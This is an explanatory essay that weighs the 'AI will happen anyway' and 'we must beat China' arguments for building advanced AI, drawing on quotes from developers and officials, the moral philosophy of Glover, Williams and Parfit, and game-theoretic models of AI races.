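# "AI is going to happen anyway" and "we must beat China" as justifications for building advanced AI

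## What the two arguments claim

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop advanced AI by training very large neural networks on text, images and computer code. The American companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Several people who founded or run the American companies have warned that the technology could do enormous harm, but they continue to build it. They and their governments often give two reasons. The inevitability argument holds that somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one actor does, so building it is permissible or even right. The race argument holds that the United States must build it quickly because China would otherwise build it first or take the lead.

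People who argue about the AI race often have different technologies in mind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though there is no settled definition. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed by Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, described it as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to a different test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI exists once AI can create $100 billion in profits. A program could pass that test by doing a few lucrative things well. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. These distinctions matter because American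 firms would lose customers if China led in chatbots, but a Chinese lead in superintelligence might be far more damaging, supposing the system obeyed its makers.

### Why the builders owe a reason

AI developers need a defence that makers of ordinary software don't, because they themselves have described their product as dangerous. When OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015, it wrote that it was hard to imagine how much AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", a line that the AI Now Institute quotes. Three weeks earlier, in an email that OpenAI later published, co-founder Sam Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". In the *Second Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers list the dangers he sees in AGI, from the replacement of the whole human workforce to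 extinction, but he still founded xAI.

The AI Now Institute distrusts such warnings because it thinks talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. If that is right, developers have less danger to justify, but the race argument is also weaker. A system that can't cause a catastrophe probably can't give China lasting control over anyone else either.

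### The inevitability argument

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Others will build advanced AI whatever this developer does.
2. If this developer abstains, things turn out the same, or they turn out worse because someone less careful takes the empty place.
3. Doing a dangerous thing is permissible when abstaining would not reduce the danger, and may be right when taking part reduces it.
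4. So this developer may build advanced AI, and perhaps should.

People seldom state the moral step. The factual steps appear almost word for word in an email that Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway", he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people working on it would receive start-up-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the full exchange from the court record. The email is Exhibit 1 in Musk's case, although the *Second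 Amended Complaint* quotes the key sentence without the word "anyway".

Altman reasons from the claim that no one can stop humanity from ever developing AI to the claim that one more well-funded laboratory leaves everything else unchanged. The first claim is easy to believe, but the second does not follow from it. Even if AI is inevitable, another laboratory could affect when the technology arrives, how many competitors there are and how much care they take.

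The claim about abstaining also has two versions that conflict. The excuse "it would have happened anyway" assumes that a developer's participation makes no difference, but the recommendation "better us than Google" assumes that it does. Altman's email relies on the second version, and anyone who does so has to count the whole difference his participation makes, including any haste a new competitor adds.

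### The race argument

The race argument has more parts, and nearly all of them concern facts about the world:

1. China is trying to build the most powerful AI first, or would get there first if the United States held back.
2. A Chinese lead would be very bad and hard to reverse.
3. Racing makes an American lead likely, and more likely than it would otherwise be.
4. The gain from that lead outweighs the danger that racing adds.
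5. So the United States must race.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose cover reads "Winning the Race", is the best-known official statement. In a preface, Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The opening sentences, as Asia Times quoted them when the plan was released in July, place the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" and continue, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". There the plan also says the winner will gain economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest with the space race. The passage is mostly the claim about what a lead is worth, and it names no rival and gives no weight to the danger that hurrying might add.

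*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), objects to the comparison with space. It argues that the space race ended with the Moon landing, whereas AI has no such endpoint. If that is right, the United States would have to hold its lead year after year and accept the added risk for as long as it did so.

Vice President JD Vance gave the China argument its most quoted form in May 2025, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" if the United States paused and China did not. He was asking a question and giving a reason to fear pausing alone, though the remark is often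 cited as a flat rejection of pausing. In the same conversation, he worried about teenagers attached to chatbots and about a world without working cybersecurity.

The claim that the gain outweighs the danger depends on comparing two quantities. The first is how much racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead, multiplied by how bad that lead would be. The second is how much racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. If, to use invented numbers, racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points and adds 2 points to the chance of a catastrophe, it comes out ahead only when the catastrophe is less than ten times as bad as the Chinese lead. Someone who has human extinction in mind is unlikely to accept that it is, but someone thinking of a serious, recoverable accident may readily do so. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated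 the conclusion without the calculation when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, citing the speed of American AI development as evidence. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which one state takes defensive steps, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure.

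### What the arguments are used for, and by whom

People use these arguments to defend building advanced AI at all, building it faster, and accepting fewer safeguards. A reason to do one of these is often not a reason to do the others.

Altman's 2015 email was about whether to build advanced AI at all. In the same paragraph he promised that the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", so he did not treat inevitability as a reason for fewer rules. Vance's argument on Glenn Beck's radio show was about speed. According to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he said the United States was already ahead of China and called the race to stay ahead critical. Hegseth went further in his remark and accepted weaker safeguards, as did Senator Ted Cruz in a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote. Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers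 with European style regulations". *America's AI Action Plan* is more mixed than its title suggests. On its web page for the plan, the government promises to remove "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", but also to invest in research on controlling AI systems and in ways of evaluating them.

The belief that others will build AI regardless gives a developer some reason to take part but no reason to hurry, because AI that is coming anyway will still come if the developer spends another year on testing. Using this belief to defend weaker safeguards can also backfire, because a laboratory that justifies its existence by being more careful than its rivals weakens that justification with each precaution it drops.

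Fear of a Chinese lead likewise supports staying ahead, which does not always require going faster. The web page for *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as the current global leader in data centres, computing hardware and models, and a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety. The same fear supports the plan's tighter controls on chip exports, which slow China down without speeding up any American laboratory. Vance's worry about a one-sided pause also does not apply to a joint one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between two people, the advocate of a pause proposes that both countries build the means for a pause in advance, and agree on a red line that would trigger it and on what they would need to see before resuming.

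The strength of both arguments also depends on who makes them. A researcher deciding whether to take a job can say with some plausibility that another qualified person would fill it, unless his skills are very rare. But that bears only on his own employment, not on whether the laboratory's plans are sound. A company has a weaker claim to be replaceable, because it can bring new money and competitors into the field, and it profits from believing that its restraint would be futile. A company that uses the race argument must also assume that its own freedom of action serves the national lead. This may not hold, since the firm may be one of several, or its rivals may copy whatever it releases.

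The inevitability argument is weakest when a government makes it. A government can make laws for every laboratory on its territory and negotiate with the governments that control the rest, so when it calls advanced AI inevitable, it is partly predicting its own inaction. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that the idea of a race to AGI with its own momentum gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". The race argument suits a government better than anyone else, because only a government could trade off a national lead against a national danger or offer China a deal.

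### What would make either one sufficient

A sufficient justification is a reason that settles the matter by itself. If the race argument were sufficient and its premises were true, building advanced AI would be justified regardless of any other consideration, including the wishes of people who never agreed to the risk and other ways of keeping China from dominating. A partial justification counts in favour of building but can be outweighed. For example, having a sick passenger is a reason to drive fast, but the danger to people in the road can outweigh it.

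The race argument is sufficient only if all four of its premises are true, which is a high standard when several are uncertain. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Defenders can fairly reply that no government waits for certainty, and that even a modest chance of subjection to a foreign power would warrant a large effort. But an argument based on weighing risks must also count the danger that racing adds.

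The findings that would help or hurt each premise are fairly easy to name.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Others will build it regardless | Several independent teams close behind, each with its own money and chips | A few suppliers or governments able to stop everyone by refusing; comparable technologies that states have held back |
| Abstaining changes nothing, or makes things worse | Rivals reach the same point at about the same date, with less care | New entrants bring the date forward or push others to cut testing |
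| A dangerous act is permissible if abstaining would not reduce the danger | The principle gives acceptable verdicts in other cases | It excuses conduct that almost everyone condemns |
| China is trying to get there first | Chinese money and chips going into AGI, or ready to if America slowed | Chinese effort going mainly elsewhere; Chinese acceptance of limits that others can check |
| A Chinese lead would be very bad | A lead that lasts long enough to turn into military or political control | Followers that catch up before the leader can use its advantage |
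| Racing makes an American lead likely | The gap widens when American firms speed up | Copying and theft close the gap as fast as it opens |
| The gain outweighs the added danger | Safety work keeps pace with faster development | Haste leads developers to skip tests or to release systems they cannot control |

Critics contest several of these rows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Douthat in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the two countries' aims differ so much that "race" is hardly the right word. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who writes on technology and US–China relations, calls it a "false narrative" that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. The essayist Gwern supposes that America reaches AGI a year or two before China, and asks what America would do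 while China caught up. A defender of the race argument could answer that even a short lead might be decisive, but would have to explain how America would use it.

Measurements cannot settle whether an act becomes permissible when someone else would have done it anyway, with the same result. Two people could agree about every date, budget and chip shipment and still disagree about this.

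## If someone else would build it, may you build it?

Philosophers were arguing about this in the 1970s, usually with weapons research as the example. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa made much the same argument. Glover worries that this argument would excuse too much. Somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so if the argument excuses the scientist, it seems to excuse those people too.

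Hardly anyone accepts the excuse in those cases, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results.

### Glover's bandits and the weapons scientist

People who say "it makes no difference" may mean that their act makes very little difference, or that it makes none. Glover treats these claims separately and illustrates the first with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they return, but now they have moral scruples. Each lunch consists of a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the village has again lost its lunch. Glover concludes that where a harm comes in degrees, each contributor has done his fraction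 of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle does not apply to an election, where a vote beyond the winning margin changes nothing.

Competitive pressure among AI developers seems more like the stolen beans, where each small contribution adds to the harm, than like the votes, where a contribution matters only if it changes the result. Each new competitor makes the others hurry a little more, and a developer can't treat its own contribution as zero just because no one could measure it.

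"Someone else will do it" is harder to answer, because one person's refusal may make no difference. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover rejects this reply, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons's argument that the result depends on how the act is described. If the description includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, then everyone acting that way makes no difference either. If the description leaves out what other people will do, following the test can be disastrous. Glover's example is a state in a nuclear stand-off that considers only what would happen if everyone disarmed, disarms alone, and is annihilated.

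Glover thinks it is better to count all the side effects. The scientist who refuses could do useful research instead, which the next candidate might not have done. His refusal slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job while disapproving of it, he may spend years pretending, and dishonesty is hard to confine to one part of life. Glover also describes "spirals", such as a run on a currency, in which each sale reduces confidence and leads more people to sell.

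These effects usually count against taking the job, but Glover admits they don't always. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it. But a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The founder of an AI laboratory is much more like Russell than the unknown scientist. His decision to build attracts investors and staff, and other companies react to it, which is how a spiral starts.

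Other objections do not depend on results. One is about fairness. If eight men offer to push a car up a hill, it seems wrong for one of them to stroll alongside, even if six would be enough. Glover replies that the stroller makes the others push harder, whereas someone who stays at home on election day burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that a person who cares about fairness may think shirking wrong even when it doesn't burden the others. Another objection comes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks that someone who keeps his hands clean while others suffer for it gives too much weight to his own virtue.

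### George the chemist

Bernard Williams defended something close to Solzhenitsyn's position. Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. He is in poor health, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to another man, who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

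A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would tell George to accept and would find the answer obvious. Williams traces this to a doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that if I know a worse outcome will follow when I hold back, I am responsible for that outcome, even if someone else's choice brings it about.

Williams concludes that George should not take the job. He argues that George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. To demand that he drop that opposition because another man's zeal has changed the utilitarian calculation is to treat his deepest convictions as one satisfaction among many, and Williams calls that an attack on his integrity. The objection does not depend on the guilt George would feel. If accepting is the best act, then by the utilitarian's own standards that guilt is irrational and should carry little or no weight.

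Williams is less sure about a second case. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposes that Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. He also doesn't let the captain shift the blame to Jim. If the captain said that Jim's refusal left him no alternative, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase".

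Glover was not persuaded by Williams's argument about integrity. He thought a person could examine his moral feelings, set aside those that don't fit with the rest, and still be himself. Glover also imagines Jim explaining that he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must therefore protect his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

An AI developer who believes that his participation might prevent a catastrophe is more like Jim than George, because so much is at stake. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas the developer is guessing. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, and nobody outside the laboratory has asked its founder to take the risk on their behalf. Most founders don't resemble George either, since they want advanced AI to exist. Williams's argument best supports a researcher who thinks that no one should build advanced AI and declines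 a job for that reason. It is a weaker case against an enthusiast, although on Williams's view he is still responsible for whatever he builds, as the captain is for the shooting.

### Parfit on what people do together

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) uses a series of rescues and murders to show that the effect of one person's act is sometimes the right thing to measure and sometimes badly incomplete. In the first rescue, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. I could be one of the four, but if I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place and I can save ten other people on my own. Parfit says that I should go, because the miners will live either way. An act benefits people, in the relevant sense, only if they would have been worse off without it.

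That is a precise statement of the replaceability argument, and it supports the researcher who says that his refusal would change nothing. By the same reasoning, he must also ask what else he could do with his time.

In an example of Parfit's, two people, X and Y, shoot someone, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit concludes that an act that harms no one by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He thinks any plausible moral theory has to accept this, whether or not it judges acts by their results alone.

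Parfit defines the set as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have occurred. He illustrates the rule with two more murders. In both, X tricks me into drinking a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes.

- In one, Y kills me painlessly before the poison works, and would have killed me even if X had done nothing. X and Y have together harmed me.
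- In the other, Y kills me only because this is the unavoidable side effect of saving another person, and because he knows that I am about to die. Had X not poisoned me, Y would have left me alone. Only X has harmed me, and Y did what he ought to have done.

A developer who says that AI is coming anyway claims to be like the rescuer in the last case. The claim is believable only if he would stop building once everyone else had stopped. If he wants the profits or the medical advances and would keep building regardless, he is like the Y who would have killed me anyway.

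Parfit's rule is awkward for two laboratories that are each building only because the other is. If either stopped, the other would too, so each could prevent the whole harm alone, and neither can say that stopping would change nothing. That excuse works only if at least one rival would continue whatever anyone else did.

Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances. It may be sensible to disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not disregard the same chance of killing a million. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that eight billion people die causes eight million deaths in expectation. Some people reject using expected values when probabilities are this uncertain. Even so, "our part in it is small" is a poor defence when the possible harm is so large.

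### A careful developer at the frontier

George's colleague also argued that the other candidate would do more damage. AI laboratories rely on this argument much more than on the claim that they make no difference. It was Altman's reasoning in 2015 when he wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to think and behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

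The comparison with George fails in one important respect, because George would do good by working slowly. Glover's scientist even considers working at the lowest speed that won't get him dismissed. But a laboratory that wants influence at the frontier has to build the dangerous technology about as fast as its rivals do.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for thinking it must work on large models. The most persuasive is that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so nobody could study them in smaller ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

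These are good reasons for careful people to have access to frontier models. They are weaker reasons for founding another company to build them, because outside researchers could do some of the same work on models that already exist. Anthropic answers that research isn't enough, and that an organisation also has to know how to put the results into real systems quickly. That seems right for some safety work, though it is hard to say how much.

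Anthropic acknowledges that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and says it must make every effort to avoid this. Its record gives reason for both hope and fear. It gave up an early lead when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. But people deeply worried about AI also did a good deal to start the race they now want to make safer. Anthropic says that members of its founding team had earlier worked out scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably with size and data, and had led the training of GPT-3, which it calls arguably the first modern large language model.

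The researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the 2023 document, found it unpersuasive about risk. He objected that it does not discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to speed up. He also objected that it does not explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. Both objections are central to the argument, because a careful laboratory is worth having only if it stays careful and does not make the others worse.

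Anthropic's bet also depends on the safety problem being solvable. In its most pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. A careful builder would then cause the same catastrophe as a careless one. The company says that in this case no one should develop very advanced AI, and that its own role would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

### One careful laboratory after another

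DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015 as the alternative to Google. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to AGI before it did. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, they left because they disagreed with OpenAI about how carefully people should build powerful AI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI over its direction. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence.

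The founders had other motives too, including ambition and money, and the safety argument explains some of these companies better than others. But one founder after another justified starting a company by saying that the existing developers could not be trusted with the technology. OpenAI started as the careful alternative in 2015, and by 2021 a new company had been founded as a careful alternative to OpenAI.

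George's colleague was talking about a single post, so George could keep the zealous man out by taking it. New AI laboratories did not displace existing ones in this way. Google kept building after OpenAI appeared, and OpenAI kept building after Anthropic appeared. Each founder hoped to replace a worse developer with a better one but instead increased the number of developers.

Glover considers a related objection to consequentialism, that most people bend subtle arguments towards their own interests, so these arguments would do harm if everyone accepted them. He thinks people are less dim than this suggests and can learn to notice spirals. But capable and ambitious people find it unusually easy to believe "I would be more careful than they are", and a founder who makes this argument in public gives the next founder the same argument to use.

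### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI is 20% without a new laboratory. A careful newcomer then enters, with a one-in-four chance of building the technology first. If it does, the risk is 10%. If a rival builds it first, the risk is 20% plus r percentage points, where r is the risk added by the extra haste that the newcomer's entry caused.

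With the newcomer, the total risk is a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of (20 + r)%, or (17.5 + 0.75r)%. That is below 20% only if r is less than about 3.3 points. If the newcomer makes its rivals 2 points more dangerous, the total falls to 19%. If it makes them 5 points more dangerous, the total rises to 21.25%, even though the newcomer's own risk is less than half that of its rivals.

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

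| Change to the example | Entry lowers total risk only if r is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 points |
| The newcomer has an even chance of being first | 10 points |
| The newcomer has a one-in-ten chance of being first | 1.1 points |
| Competition raises the newcomer's own risk from 10% to 15% | 1.7 points |
| The newcomer ends up as risky as its rivals | 0 |
| Entry also costs everyone safety work worth 1 point of risk | 2 points |
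| Entry also costs everyone safety work worth 2.5 points of risk | 0 |

The rows about safety work add a factor that the original example left out. Another well-funded laboratory may make advanced AI arrive sooner, which would leave everybody, including the newcomer, less time to learn how to control it. If a year of research would have cut the risk by 2.5 points, a newcomer that brings the date forward by a year loses its entire advantage, even if its rivals cut no corners.

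The example also assumes that only the first system built poses a risk. Suppose instead that the careful laboratory builds its system first and the careless one builds its own a year later, still with a 20% risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%, compared with 20% if the careful laboratory had never existed. Being first helps only if the winner can then stop the others, persuade them to copy its methods, or protect the world from what they build. Defenders of the argument seldom say which of these they expect.

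Some of the omitted effects favour the newcomer. If it publishes safety methods that its rivals adopt, or gives lawmakers evidence that leads to better rules, r could be negative, and its entry would reduce the risk. This is probably the best form of Anthropic's case, because it holds even if Anthropic never comes first. Evidence for it would be rivals adopting a safety method they would otherwise have neglected, or a government acting on a warning that only a frontier developer could have given.

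Nobody knows the value of r or any of the other numbers. The founder usually chooses them, and he has an incentive to see himself as careful and his effect on everyone else as small. An estimate by someone with no stake in the company would be more trustworthy.

### Who makes "anyway" true

Suppose five laboratories are at the frontier, and each says it builds only because the others will. Each is right about the others, but the other four give the same excuse for building. If all five stopped together, advanced AI might not arrive for a long time. The laboratories are helping to cause what they predict, unlike astronomers who forecast an eclipse.

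The obvious reply is that each of the five laboratories can decide only for itself. If one finds this objection convincing and closes, the others will hire its staff and take its customers, leaving frontier development to people whom the objection did not persuade. Glover's disarming state made the same mistake. The reply is strong as advice about what one company should do tomorrow if everyone else's behaviour is fixed.

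Collective restraint may be possible even when one party's restraint would change little. Parfit describes fishermen on a large lake who are catching too many fish. Each is right that his own restraint would hardly affect the stock, so none of them holds back, and after a few seasons they can't feed their children. Together they could have saved the lake at any time, so they would have been wrong to say "we cannot stop this."

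Showing that joint restraint is impossible requires evidence about what governments and chip suppliers could do, which one company's market share doesn't provide. Parfit distinguishes political solutions, which make the harmful choice impossible or disadvantageous, from moral ones, in which people become willing to do their share. He notes that political solutions are much harder to achieve where no government has authority over the parties, citing the spread of nuclear weapons. No government has authority over both the United States and China on AI either.

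Parfit also discusses a joint conditional agreement, in which each party promises to hold back if all the others make the same promise. No one risks being the only one to stop, because no promise is binding until everyone has joined. He concedes that unanimity is hard to get in a large group. There are few frontier developers, which helps, but each would need a way to check that the others were keeping their word. A leading company would also have to overcome suspicion of its motives because, as AI Productivity observes, a pause favours whoever is closest to the frontier.

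People's views of what is politically possible can also change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that safety advocates, including his own company, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He said these were not enough, but "they have felt like all that was possible". He added that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the preceding months. Judging what is politically possible means judging how willing other people are to act, and AI companies have some influence over that willingness through what they publish and what they ask of lawmakers.

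Parfit would therefore not excuse a developer merely because it chose its best option while the others carried on. The developer should also have asked whether it belonged to a group that could do better by acting together, and if it could have persuaded the group to do so, it should have. So a laboratory that says it cannot stop alone has a reason to support limits that would bind all its competitors, and to say in advance what agreement it would accept. If it lobbies against such limits, it helps keep its competitors free to continue, which is the reason it gives for not stopping.

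## What models of races say about when racing makes sense

Like the laboratories, governments say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and they add that it would be dangerous. Whether they are right depends on what the rival would do and how bad each outcome would be. Researchers can state both exactly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest models of an AI race, two players, usually the United States and China, each choose whether to race or hold back.

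### Three dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing lets it win if the rival holds back and avoid defeat if the rival races. Yet both sides would prefer joint restraint to a race between them. A promise to hold back is useless without enforcement, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

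A trust dilemma differs only in that each side does better by holding back if the other holds back. If the other races, it still does better by racing. The game is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A hunter goes after the hare only if he suspects his partner will too.

A security dilemma can turn a trust dilemma into a race. Suppose Washington builds a huge data centre because it fears falling behind. Beijing sees the data centre but doesn't know why it was built, so it becomes less confident of American restraint and builds one too. Washington then takes the Chinese data centre as proof that it was right to worry. Both governments have acted rationally, even though they would have preferred not to race.

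Advocates of racing usually assume that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call this assumption a central tenet of the view they oppose. They and several other critics argue that the technology's danger makes the game a trust dilemma instead.

### A worked example

Suppose each side scores 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side scores higher by racing whatever the other does (5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), even though both racing leaves each with 1 instead of 4. Now let r be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that takes 10 points from each side. Each side's expected score then falls by 10r in every outcome where anyone races.

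| Outcome for one side | Score | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 − 10r | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 − 10r | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | −10r | 0 | −1 | −2 |

At r = 0.2, the game has become a trust dilemma. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but racing is still better if the rival races (−1 rather than −2).

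Neither side knows what the other will do, so let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected scores are:

- for holding back, 4p − 10r(1 − p), which equals 4p − 10r + 10rp;
- for racing, p(5 − 10r) + (1 − p)(1 − 10r), which equals 4p + 1 − 10r.

The terms 4p and −10r appear in both, so they cancel. Holding back is better only when p is greater than 1/(10r). At r = 0.1, p would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so holding back is never better. At r = 0.2, it is better if the rival is more likely than not to hold back. At r = 0.5, it is better if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in five.

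The danger affects this side's decision only in combination with p, because it is a reason to stop only if the rival might stop too. If the rival races, both sides face the risk of catastrophe whatever this side does.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The two sides choose once and at the same time, have the same scores, and can't influence each other's choices. Restraint by both carries no risk, and one racer is exactly as dangerous as two. Changing the numbers at r = 0.2 shows how much the results depend on these assumptions.

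| Change to the example | Holding back is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Racing alone scores 6 | never better |
| Racing alone scores 4 | 33% |
| Being left behind scores −3 before the risk | 80% |
| A catastrophe costs 20 points | 25% |
| Two racers bring a 25% risk, one racer still 20% | 33% |

Two people can accept all of this algebra and still disagree about whether to race, because they estimate its inputs differently. Someone will favor racing if they think that catastrophe is unlikely, that China would probably cheat, or that victory is worth a great deal. Whether they call the situation a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on the same estimates.

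The critics' examples have the same limitation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate the trust dilemma with scores of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With those scores, restraint is better whenever the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of restraining itself. They reasonably infer that an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed some violations. But the one-in-nine threshold depends on scores chosen for illustration.

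Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead start with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, joint racing 2 and being left behind 0. They first lower joint racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, which leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. They then lower racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and raise joint restraint to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own. Only these later changes produce a trust dilemma, so a reader who accepts everything they say about danger but expects the winner to dominate could keep the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum might have done better to subtract the risk from racing alone as well, since a lone racer can also lose control of what it builds.

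### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful several teams would be in a race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

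A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams, it runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

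This explains why a crowded race is dangerous. As the number of teams grows, each becomes less likely to win, and so to be the one whose carelessness matters. Each team therefore expects less harm from skipping a precaution, while the benefit stays the same.

The formulas also give the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. These are the results for μ = 1, where a team's maximum gain from capability equals its maximum gain from dropping its precautions.

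| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Their own | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Their own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams nearly always increase it. Extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. For example, with μ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

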